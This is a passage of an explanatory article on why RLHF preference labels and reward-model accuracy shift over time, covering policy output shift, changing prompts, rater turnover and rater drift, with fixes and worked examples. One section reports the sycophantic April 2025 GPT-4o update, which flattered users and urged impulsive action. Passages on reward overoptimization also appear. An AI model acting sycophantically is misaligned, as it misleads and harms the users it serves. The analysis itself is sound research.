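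Close pairs also make a reward model look less accurate. In Meta's helpfulness test set, Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the pairs in which they judged one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those in which they judged it negligibly better. If a test set contained only these two kinds of pairs, and the share of significantly better ones fell from half to a fifth, measured accuracy would fall from 67.7% to 59.9% with the same reward model and rating standards.

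### CharacterFlywheel's fall in accuracy between batches

Nie and colleagues tested four reward models on four batches of preference data from late 2024. Each reward model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, trained on all the data up to a given date. The pairs came from two kinds of task. In static chat, raters judged the final responses in an existing conversation. In interactive chat, they talked to the character themselves and compared two responses after each turn. These are the accuracies on static chat:

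| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own static batch to between 56% and 58% on the three later ones. On interactive chat it fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. If some of the own-batch pairs were also in the training data, memorization would explain part of the fall. Closer pairs can't explain all of it, because later models scored 72% to 75% on the same static batches, though memorization may have raised those scores too.

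Changes to the guidelines are unlikely to be the main cause, since the team deliberately kept the guidelines almost constant. The team did change some of the questions to raters in response to new features and observed failures, and it adjusted the guidelines for versions 13 to 15 after version 12 overused emojis.

Slow changes in public taste are also a poor explanation. The September and October cutoffs are only 25 days apart, and if taste had drifted gradually, the September model should have done worse on the December batch than on the October one. It did no worse.

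Policy output shift, new prompts, rater turnover and within-rater drift could all have contributed, and their effects can't be separated here. Meta released new versions of the policy during this period and drew conversations from recent user traffic, and the accuracy figures aren't broken down by rater.

The bottom row of the table gives some reason to think that changes in the inputs were important. On every static batch, the December model did at least as well as the model trained when that batch was new. If raters had reversed their standards for the same kind of response, a single set of scores couldn't have fitted both the old and new labels. Policy output shift creates no such conflict, because the old and new labels are about different responses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a large reward model may be able to tell a response's period from its style and learn a separate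 rule for each period.

### New prompts

In a conversation, a new policy changes the prompts as well as the answers, because each prompt includes the policy's own earlier messages. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In a trial with real users, the copy trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% greater depth of engagement and 1.6% greater breadth (how often users engaged at all). This shows that training a policy on outdated conversations can reduce engagement, though the trial did not measure the effect on the reward model's accuracy.

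Prompts also change because the users change. On Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common.

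A change in the mix of prompts can alter a ranking even if nobody's standards change. If a model wins 65% of its comparisons in English and 30% in other languages, its overall win rate is 58% when 80% of prompts are in English, but 47.5% when 50% are. As with answer length, an analyst would have to compare win rates within each language before concluding that Arena's voters had become more demanding. Even that comparison might not settle the question, because the new Russian prompts probably came mostly from new voters, so the mix of raters changed too.

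### Reweighting the old labels

A developer can try to correct for policy output shift without collecting any new labels. Ackermann and colleagues apply the standard weighting for covariate shift, known as importance weighting, to each old pair. The ratio of the pair's new probability to its old one is

$$w=\frac{p(x)\,\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{p(x)\,\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)}$$

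The raters' choice probability $P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$ and the prompt distribution $p(x)$ cancel only if they are the same in both periods, so the method is valid only when the raters' standards and the mix of prompts have not changed. If the raters or guidelines also changed, the formula would give extra weight to old judgments that might no longer apply.

In the example with the crude reward model, suppose 90% of the old pairs compare 200 words with 400 and 10% compare 400 with 800, and the new policy reverses these shares. Fitting the old pairs without weights gives $a=0.78$. The correction weights the first kind of pair by 1/9 and the second kind by 9, which gives $a=-0.78$, the best fit for the new policy's pairs. But 10% of the labels now carry 90% of the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 labels weighted this way carry about as much information as 1,230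 unweighted ones.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that shows the same cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess loss of the weighted estimate $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})+W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of labels, $W$ the largest possible weight, $C$ the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ a measure of how flexible the reward model is, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The whole bound goes to zero with enough labels, which isn't true of the unweighted estimate. But if $W$ becomes ten times larger, the second term stays the same size only if the developer has a hundred times as many labels.

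With text, the weights can become enormous because they multiply over every token (a word or part of one). If each token in two 100-token answers is 5% more likely under the new policy, the pair's weight is about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues compressed the weights in their language experiments. They limited every weight to less than 10, then raised it to the power 0.001, which kept it below 1.003. A pair that the new policy was very unlikely to write could still get a weight below 1. For example, a raw weight of $e^{-100}$ would become about 0.9.

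They compared the method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger reward model stood in for the human raters, so the rating standards couldn't change. In summarizing Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time after three stages of the corrected method. For another small model trained as a chatbot, the figures were 66.1% and 69.5%.

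The weights may account for little of this gain. At each stage, the method also resets the KL penalty so that it measures distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%. Resetting the penalty while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with two stages reached 68.6%. The 1.1-point difference between the last two is smaller than the usual variation between runs in the main experiment. The toy problem supports reweighting more strongly, since three stages with uncompressed weights brought the policy close to the best possible result.

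Computing the weights and refitting the reward model took only 52 minutes per stage, but the method requires the probability that the original policy gave to each labeled answer. A developer whose data comes from several policies would need to know which policy generated each answer and still be able to run that policy.

### Collecting fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to have raters compare the current policy's answers. Meta did this for Llama 2, collecting new preferences with the latest version of the model before each round of tuning. Unlike reweighting, this remedy works even if the old pairs contain no answers similar to the new ones.

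Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the approach over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They also used a fixed, larger reward model in place of raters, so of the six causes, only policy output shift could occur. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. The gap between the reward model's scores and the larger model's scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the policy's average score from the larger model became negative once the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the scores stayed positive at that divergence.

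The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Training on data from all the rounds worked better than using only the latest, although the pooled dataset was up to four times as large. New labels didn't always fix an already overoptimized policy. Restarting each round from the original policy gave the most reliable results, while policies that continued from where the previous round ended failed to recover. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the reward model, so the number of useful rounds may differ for a commercial assistant.

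*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports labeling the current policy's answers with an error bound that has a separate term for the mismatch between the labeled answers and the policy's own. Labeling answers closer to the current policy's reduces this mismatch, whereas adding labels on old answers only improves the fit to those answers. The bound doesn't show how many labels to collect.

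Collecting human labels takes time, and the policy keeps changing between rounds. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes newer methods that update the reward model and policy together, in one case by giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states. These methods can respond to changes in the policy much faster than contracted human labeling can. But if the updates rely on the models' own judgments, they could reinforce the models' mistakes.

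### Adapting to answers that nobody has labeled

Domain adaptation requires examples of the new answers but no labels for them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on labeled pairs from the old domain while making its internal representations of text from the old and new domains more similar. A second component, the critic, estimates the distance between the two sets of representations, and training reduces it.

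Their error bound shows what the method assumes. If $\epsilon_S$ is the error in the old domain and $\epsilon_T$ the error in the new one, then

$$\epsilon_T\;\le\;\epsilon_S+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change from one answer to a similar one, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum cost of turning one distribution of prompts and answers into the other. Both errors refer to the same true reward function, so the bound says nothing about cases where people in the new domain want something different.

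The method is relevant to Arena's change of languages. When Wu and Choudhury transferred preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%, often close to the accuracy from training on labels in the new language. The method did much less well at transferring from short pieces of argument to full student essays, where the correlation with human grades rose from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 from training on graded essays.

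Neither experiment involved successive versions of a policy, where the method has an additional risk. If the new answers are better on average, making them look like the old ones could remove some of the information the reward model needs to detect the improvement.

Fresh labels are the only safe choice when the new answers are unlike anything raters have judged. Reweighting may help if the old data has enough answers like the new ones and the reward model is too simple to fit all the data at once. Domain adaptation is worth trying when labels in the new domain are hard to get and there is good reason to think people there share the old raters' standards.

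### Why the old labels remain valid

When a policy's outputs shift, the old labels remain correct for the answers they cover, so reweighting and domain adaptation can both rely on them.

Dropping the old labels can also do harm. A developer who fitted the crude reward model only to comparisons between 400-word and 800-word answers would get $a=-1$, which rewards the policy every time it halves the length of its answers.

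## Replacement of raters and users

Unlike policy output shift, which changes the answers, rater turnover changes who judges them. A developer may hire a second vendor, start collecting in another country or language, screen applicants more strictly, or begin training on feedback from its own users. A public voting site gets new raters as it grows. The labels can then shift even if every rater, old and new, judges consistently.

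### What developers have disclosed about their raters

A few people can produce most of a dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic first invited US-based workers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. About 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, without checking how well their labels agreed with anyone else's. They also hired people on Upwork, a freelance marketplace where hourly pay made it easier to get high-quality conversations, but MTurk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the final datasets.

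With so few raters, turnover matters even if the developer recruits replacements in exactly the same way. Suppose the rate at which individual raters prefer concise answers has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and 20 raters each label the same number of pairs. Two such teams, drawn at random from the same population, would typically differ by

$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{20}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 6.3\ \text{points}$$

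More labels from each rater wouldn't reduce this difference, but more raters would. With 1,000 raters per team it would be about 0.9 points.

Anthropic's pool of workers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. The models improved over the same period, so the researchers say the change in workers makes it harder to judge how much their weekly retraining helped. They also found that some models' ratings, calculated from win rates, were closer together than in an earlier experiment. They attribute this mainly to a change in how the models sampled text, but think that different workers, or workers with higher expectations, might have contributed.

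Meta's developers reported that, when they were building Llama 2, demonstrations from different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. Demonstrations are answers that people write for a model to imitate. The developers gave no figures. Vendors could plausibly matter as much for preference pairs, but this observation doesn't establish that they do.

Ouyang and colleagues chose their training raters partly for agreeing with the researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on rankings and on flagging sensitive text. To test new raters, they then hired a second group from the same vendors without screening. Raters in the second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training raters.

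These figures measure agreement within each group, so they don't show that the two groups had similar preferences, although they are sometimes taken as evidence of this. If every rater in one group prefers the concise answer with probability 84%, and every rater in the other with probability 16%, raters agree 73% of the time within each group but only 27% of the time between groups.

The unscreened raters preferred the trained models to GPT-3 about as often as the raters who supplied the training data did. The researchers also split the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had been trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The 2.8-point drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening test, so raters from a new vendor in another country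 might be harder to predict.

Companies have disclosed much less since 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents for six families of models from five companies. OpenAI's 2022 raters were mostly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%), while Anthropic's were all in the United States and 68% White. For GPT-4 and its successors, Chalkidis found nothing about who the raters were. Anthropic said it had added some non-English feedback for Claude 2, but not how much. Google mentioned considering gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects, which may or may not include preference collection. Outsiders can therefore tell that some pools changed, but can't estimate the effect on the labels.

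### How much groups of raters disagree

Turnover shifts the labels only if the people who join judge differently from those who leave. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, and comes from Prolific, a company that recruits study participants. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted with two anonymous models at once and chose a winner. Across the 28 models compared, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

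Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have asked different questions, which some models may have answered better than others. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided the first problem in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by drawing every rater's material from one fixed set of gender-related prompts and answers. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They estimated by regression that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and that people aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 did. They included country in the regression but list no country effect among their main findings.

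The researchers then trained seven models on feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times that difference. The method of combining ratings mattered more than the raters' gender, since keeping only the majority's rating for each answer shrank the improvement from 0.242 to 0.158. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot, so a person's group was a poor guide to their rating.

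Other studies find little difference between groups. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranked models by how persuasive people found them, and reports that every demographic group came close to reproducing the overall ranking. Agreement with that ranking fell with age, although only 58 raters were 70 or over. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), raters chose between two actions in everyday scenarios, and all groups chose actions that showed a given trait about equally often. These rates are averages over many scenarios, so groups could still have made different choices in particular ones.

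The answers people choose from may explain some of this variation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a YouGov survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among model-generated answers, most of which the researchers had curated by hand to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. Ordinary models rarely offer such a range of values. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, the set contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time.

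A developer might hire raters in a more religious country, show them only secular condolence messages, and see almost no change in the labels. If a later policy writes more varied messages, the labels will show the difference between the two groups for the first time, and the developer could mistake it for a change in values. A small shift in labels after a change of vendor is therefore weak evidence that the new raters have the same preferences as the old ones.

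### Separating a change in the mix from a change within groups

A new mix of raters can move the pooled rate on its own, but in practice the groups may change at the same time. Suppose one group of raters prefers concise answers 80% of the time and another 30% of the time. The first group supplies 70% of the labels in one round and 40% in the next. The pooled rates are

$$0.7\times 80\% + 0.3\times 30\% = 65\%, \qquad 0.4\times 80\% + 0.6\times 30\% = 50\%$$

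The whole 15-point fall comes from the new mix.

Suppose the second group has also changed, and prefers concise answers only 20% of the time in the second round. The pooled rate becomes 44%, a fall of 21 points. Two equally reasonable calculations divide this fall differently. Using the groups' old rates, the change in mix accounts for 15 points and the change within the second group for 6. Using their new rates, the split is 18 and 3. The results differ because the group that changed also grew.

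A standard solution is to average the two:

$$P_2-P_1=\underbrace{\sum_g (w_{g,2}-w_{g,1})\,\frac{p_{g,1}+p_{g,2}}{2}}_{\text{composition}}+\underbrace{\sum_g (p_{g,2}-p_{g,1})\,\frac{w_{g,1}+w_{g,2}}{2}}_{\text{within groups}}$$

Here $w_{g,t}$ is group $g$'s share of the labels in round $t$, and $p_{g,t}$ is the rate at which its members prefer concise answers. Changes in composition account for 16.5 points of the fall, and changes within groups account for 4.5. The shares have to be based on labels rather than members, because a group with many members may produce few of the labels.

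The second term, change within groups, includes both people changing their minds and any turnover that the composition term misses. The composition term covers only the traits that the developer has recorded, so if the vendor replaces one set of young raters with another, the difference in their tastes counts as change within the group. If the two rounds don't use comparable answers, the second term also includes policy output shift.

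### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A developer can change whose judgment counts without replacing any raters, by giving another source of feedback more weight in training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

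OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback, it adds, can favor more agreeable answers. A simple model shows how a new weight could have this effect. Let the total reward be

$$R=(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{primary}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{user}}$$

and suppose that the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. With $\lambda=0.2$, the candid answer wins by 0.5 points. With $\lambda=0.5$, the flattering answer wins by 0.25. The numbers are invented, but they show that the policy's target can reverse while both groups' judgments stay the same.

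Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. The company followed the users' feedback and later called this the wrong decision. The user test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage from the same kind of people whose clicks the company had just added to training. A model that had learned to please users in the moment would likely pass.

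The case doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. Users and paid raters also answer different questions. A user reacts to one answer in a personal conversation, often immediately. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. If that diagnosis is right, the same users might have judged the same answers differently a month later, and a more representative sample of clicks would still have captured only short-term reactions.

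### Weighting labels to a target population

When the mix of raters is the problem, a developer can reweight the labels to match a population of its choice. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) borrows the method from survey research. Each label from group $s$ gets the weight

$$w_s=\frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_s$ its share of the rater pool. The method then copies labels in proportion to their weights, so that ordinary training code can use the result.

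In the example, a developer might want the two groups to count equally. The first round's weights are then 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for the group that likes concise answers and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for the other, which is equivalent to counting each label from the first group three times and each label from the second seven times. The weighted rate is 55%. If neither group has changed, the second round also comes to 55% under its own weights, so the apparent shift disappears. If the second group has moved from 30% to 20%, the weighted rate falls to 50%, and the 5-point drop comes from the change within that group. The developer can keep both rounds because the labels from each remain valid for the people who gave them.

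Petrova and colleagues adjust the models' scores instead of the labels. For each model $m$, they estimate a general skill $\theta_m$ and a separate adjustment $u$ for every age, ethnic and political group. They then average the adjustments using each group's share of the population:

$$\theta_m^{\text{pop}}=\theta_m+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\Big(\sum_{a} w_a u_{m,a}+\sum_{e} w_e u_{m,e}+\sum_{q} w_q u_{m,q}\Big)$$

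The three sums run over age groups, ethnic groups and political groups. The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined adjustment on the same scale as a single one. Adjusting for each trait separately requires less data than weighting every combination of traits, which for the American participants would mean 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cells. But the method assumes that age has the same effect on preferences in every ethnic and political group.

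Large weights reduce the effective amount of data, as they do when reweighting for a new policy's answers. If a group supplies 5% of 10,000 labels but makes up 30% of the target population, each of its labels gets a weight of 6, and the weighted dataset carries about as much information as 4,300 unweighted labels. The number of people matters even more. In a team of 40, that 5% might come from two raters, whose individual preferences would then represent 30% of the population.

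Weighting cannot recover a group that nobody sampled, because $S_s$ is zero and the formula is undefined. Merging the missing group with a neighboring one only hides the problem. If a pool has nobody over 70, weighting up everyone over 55 gives more influence to people aged 55 to 70. The same can happen with countries. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that its raters were born in 75 countries but live in 38, and that one or two birth countries dominate in most regions outside Europe. Weighting such a region up to its share of the world's population would mostly give more influence to raters born in those countries.

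Weighting also requires population figures and information about each rater. Petrova and colleagues limited their study to the United States and Britain partly because they needed census data. Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters a voluntary, anonymous demographic survey, which 19 people answered. The answers give a rough picture of the team, but they can't be used to weight the labels because they are anonymous.

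### Quotas and overlapping pools

A developer can avoid large weights by recruiting to the same quotas in every round. For PRISM, the researchers recruited 300 people each in Britain and the United States to match quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. They used quotas only where feasible, and *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that the full sample still leans toward White, Western and English-speaking people. Employment law can also prevent quotas. Ouyang and colleagues could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so they asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

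Quotas can differ from the population's proportions. Petrova and colleagues collected roughly equal numbers of comparisons for each of their 22 demographic groups, which gives more reliable results for small groups. The developer still has to weight the raw pool, because it doesn't resemble any real population. Group totals can also remain uneven when people belong to several groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which used the votes on 15 of the models, reports 14,266 votes from one ethnic group and 1,392 from another.

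Quotas control only the traits that the developer thought to include. A developer who is changing vendors can add a more general safeguard by having the old and new pools label the same pairs for a while. If the old pool prefers the concise answer in 65% of 1,000 shared pairs and the new pool in 50%, the developer has measured a 15-point effect of turnover without knowing anyone's age or country. The standard error would be about 2 points if the labels were independent, and larger if a few people supplied most of them. Community Alignment includes similar overlap by design, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 sets of answers.

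The old and new raters have to label a shared set of answers before the old raters leave. This measures the difference between the two pools only for the kinds of answers in the set, so the set should include answers people are likely to disagree about. A developer can use the result to decide how to compare the two rounds, or whether to give the reward model the rater's pool as an input, but not to determine which pool is right.

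### Who should count

Every weighting scheme needs a target population, which developers can't determine from the data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that the right way to select raters depends on what their judgments are for. If raters extend the designers' judgment, the developer should choose people who reproduce it, and can test them against labels the designers wrote. If a vendor's raters depart from those labels, the developer should have them trained better or replace the vendor, whatever the raters' demographics. If raters provide evidence about some fact, such as whether medical advice is sound, expertise matters more than representativeness. The developer needs a sample that represents the wider public only if raters have authority to decide on the public's behalf.

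The target mix of raters may also vary with the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, raters from that group should perhaps count for more. A single set of population weights would give a small group little influence on every prompt, even those that particularly affect it.

If the target is "our users", it changes as the user base changes. Early customers of OpenAI's programming interface came from a waiting list that began with the company's own employees, which tilted the group toward their networks. By the spring of 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If people who like concise answers were 80% of an assistant's early users and are 50% of its current ones, the target rate in the example falls from 70% to 55%. A developer who wants to serve current users should then reweight every round, even those in which the raters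 stayed the same. If the target is instead a country's adult population, growth in the user base is no reason to change the weights.

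## Changes within the same rater: experience, fatigue and unstable judgments

Even when a developer keeps the same raters, their judgments can change. Raters become more accurate as they learn the task during their first hours. They tire during a session and become less accurate until they rest. Over weeks or months they may also recalibrate as their idea of a good answer slowly changes, which may have happened to voters on Arena. Raters also sometimes answer the same question differently at random, with no consistent direction to the changes.

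### What each process looks like in the data

A developer needs two kinds of test item to tell these processes apart. Anchor items, which the same rater judges more than once, show whether that rater's choices have changed. Calibration items, which have an answer that any careful rater should give, show whether the rater's accuracy has changed.

| Process | Calibration items | Repeated judgments | Response times |
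|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Accuracy rises, then levels off | Early choices change, later ones settle | Fall quickly, then level off |
| Fatigue | Accuracy falls in a session and recovers after rest | Less consistent late in a session | Shorter if raters hurry, longer if their attention wanders |
| Recalibration | Little change | Changes mostly go one way and grow with time | Little change |
| Random inconsistency | Steady error rate | Changes go both ways equally, however long the gap | No trend |

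The direction of the changes is the most useful clue. Suppose a rater picks the longer answer with probability $p_1$ on one occasion and $p_2$ on a later one, and the two choices are independent. Then

$$P(\text{long, then short})-P(\text{short, then long})=p_1(1-p_2)-(1-p_1)p_2=p_1-p_2$$

If a rater's preference hasn't changed, switches in the two directions cancel out on average, whether the preference is strong or weak. If a rater judges 100 pairs twice and switches on 20 of them, ten switches each way would suggest noise. Seventeen switches toward the shorter answer and three toward the longer one would suggest a 14-percentage-point shift toward shorter answers, since noise alone produces a split this uneven only about 0.3% of the time.

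Even random inconsistency shrinks the score gaps that a reward model learns. If a rater prefers one answer with probability $p$ but guesses on a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, they pick that answer with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon/2$. With guesses on 40% of pairs, an 80% preference appears as 68%, and the fitted score gap falls from 1.39 points to 0.75. When a team becomes less attentive, its preferences therefore appear weaker.

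### Learning and fatigue

*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) summarizes earlier crowdsourcing studies in which labels became more reliable toward the end of a session, while labeling times dropped quickly and then leveled off. The researchers reanalyzed sentiment labels that 44 students had given to tweets about a 2016 US presidential debate. Once the students had some practice, their labels were more reliable on easy tweets than on difficult ones. The researchers inferred reliability from the performance of a model trained on the labels, and they call the study preliminary.

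Accuracy can be measured more directly with image labels because each image has a correct answer. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories. The workers were 94.9% accurate on average, but the accuracy of 18 of them fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 images and the last 100. If every worker had been 95% accurate throughout, chance would have produced only one or two drops of that size. Other workers labeled the same images accurately, so the images themselves don't explain the drops.

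The workers' curves differ a lot. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered fully. A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session and declined in the second half. Half of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks, so these checks can miss serious lapses. But fewer than 1% of workers had large declines, and the task was short and easy.

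Longer and harder work may have a larger effect. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. They also cite an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts matched the supervised final versions less closely as each day went on. The match partly recovered after the midday break, which recalibration wouldn't explain.

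The evidence is harder to interpret when the task has no answer key. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native Setswana-speaking students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in seven batches after a short training phase. Agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average run of consecutive identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labeling without much thought.

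Runs of the same label could also lengthen while a student stays attentive, if the tweets change or the student moves the line between negative and neutral. If label $k$ has share $p_k$ and the tweets come in random order, the average run length is about $1/(1-\sum_k p_k^2)$. The final dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so a perfectly attentive rater would average about 1.6 tweets per run. A rater who used the three labels for 60%, 33% and 7% of tweets would average about 1.9.

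Labeling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement in this study. The median time per label fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was stable, so it looks more like learning than carelessness. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students had stopped getting faster.

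Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement varied most with scheduling. It was 98 on tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other, and 65 on tweets labeled more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that students working at the same time had a similar context and energy level. Students who labeled a tweet in the same minute might also have been sitting together and talking. The later batches had the longest gaps, partly because of university deadlines, so the effects of scheduling and tenure overlap. No student judged the same tweet twice, so we can't tell from the data who changed or in which direction.

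### How often raters repeat their own choices

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had originally called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

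With so few comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the overall figure is about 11 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some changes may not have been reversals, because a rater who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as having changed. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the strong preferences. This makes the test labels more dependable, but the results are less informative about close calls, which become more common as models improve.

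Coarser judgments can be more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. They gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and the two scores never differed by more than one point.

Average preferences can be stable even when individual raters are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about how AI answers should include advertising, repeatedly split the judgments into random halves, and estimated preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was at least 0.966, where 1 is perfect. But random halves contain the same mixture of early and late judgments, so this test can't detect drift, whereas splitting the data by date would.

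### Simplified reasoning or noise

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate real changes in moral judgment from random ones. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents, past crimes and expected gain in life years. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time. The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions.

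The researchers measured response stability, the share of times that a participant gave their own most common answer to a repeated comparison. On average, participants gave a different answer 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the comparison involved difficult trade-offs.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 68% in the memory study, which measures how often people gave the same answer on two occasions. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will give the same answer twice with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$, and for someone who gives it 94% of the time, the probability is 89%. The least stable kidney comparisons may therefore have been about as unstable as people's preferences between chatbot answers. Pure guessing would produce departures less than 50% of the time, because the usual answer is whichever one the participant gave more often. A participant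 who tossed a coin would depart from it about 34% of the time over six showings and 38% over ten.

Model stability measures whether the reasoning behind the choices changed. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the participant's 60 choices. They then had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 new choices and calculated

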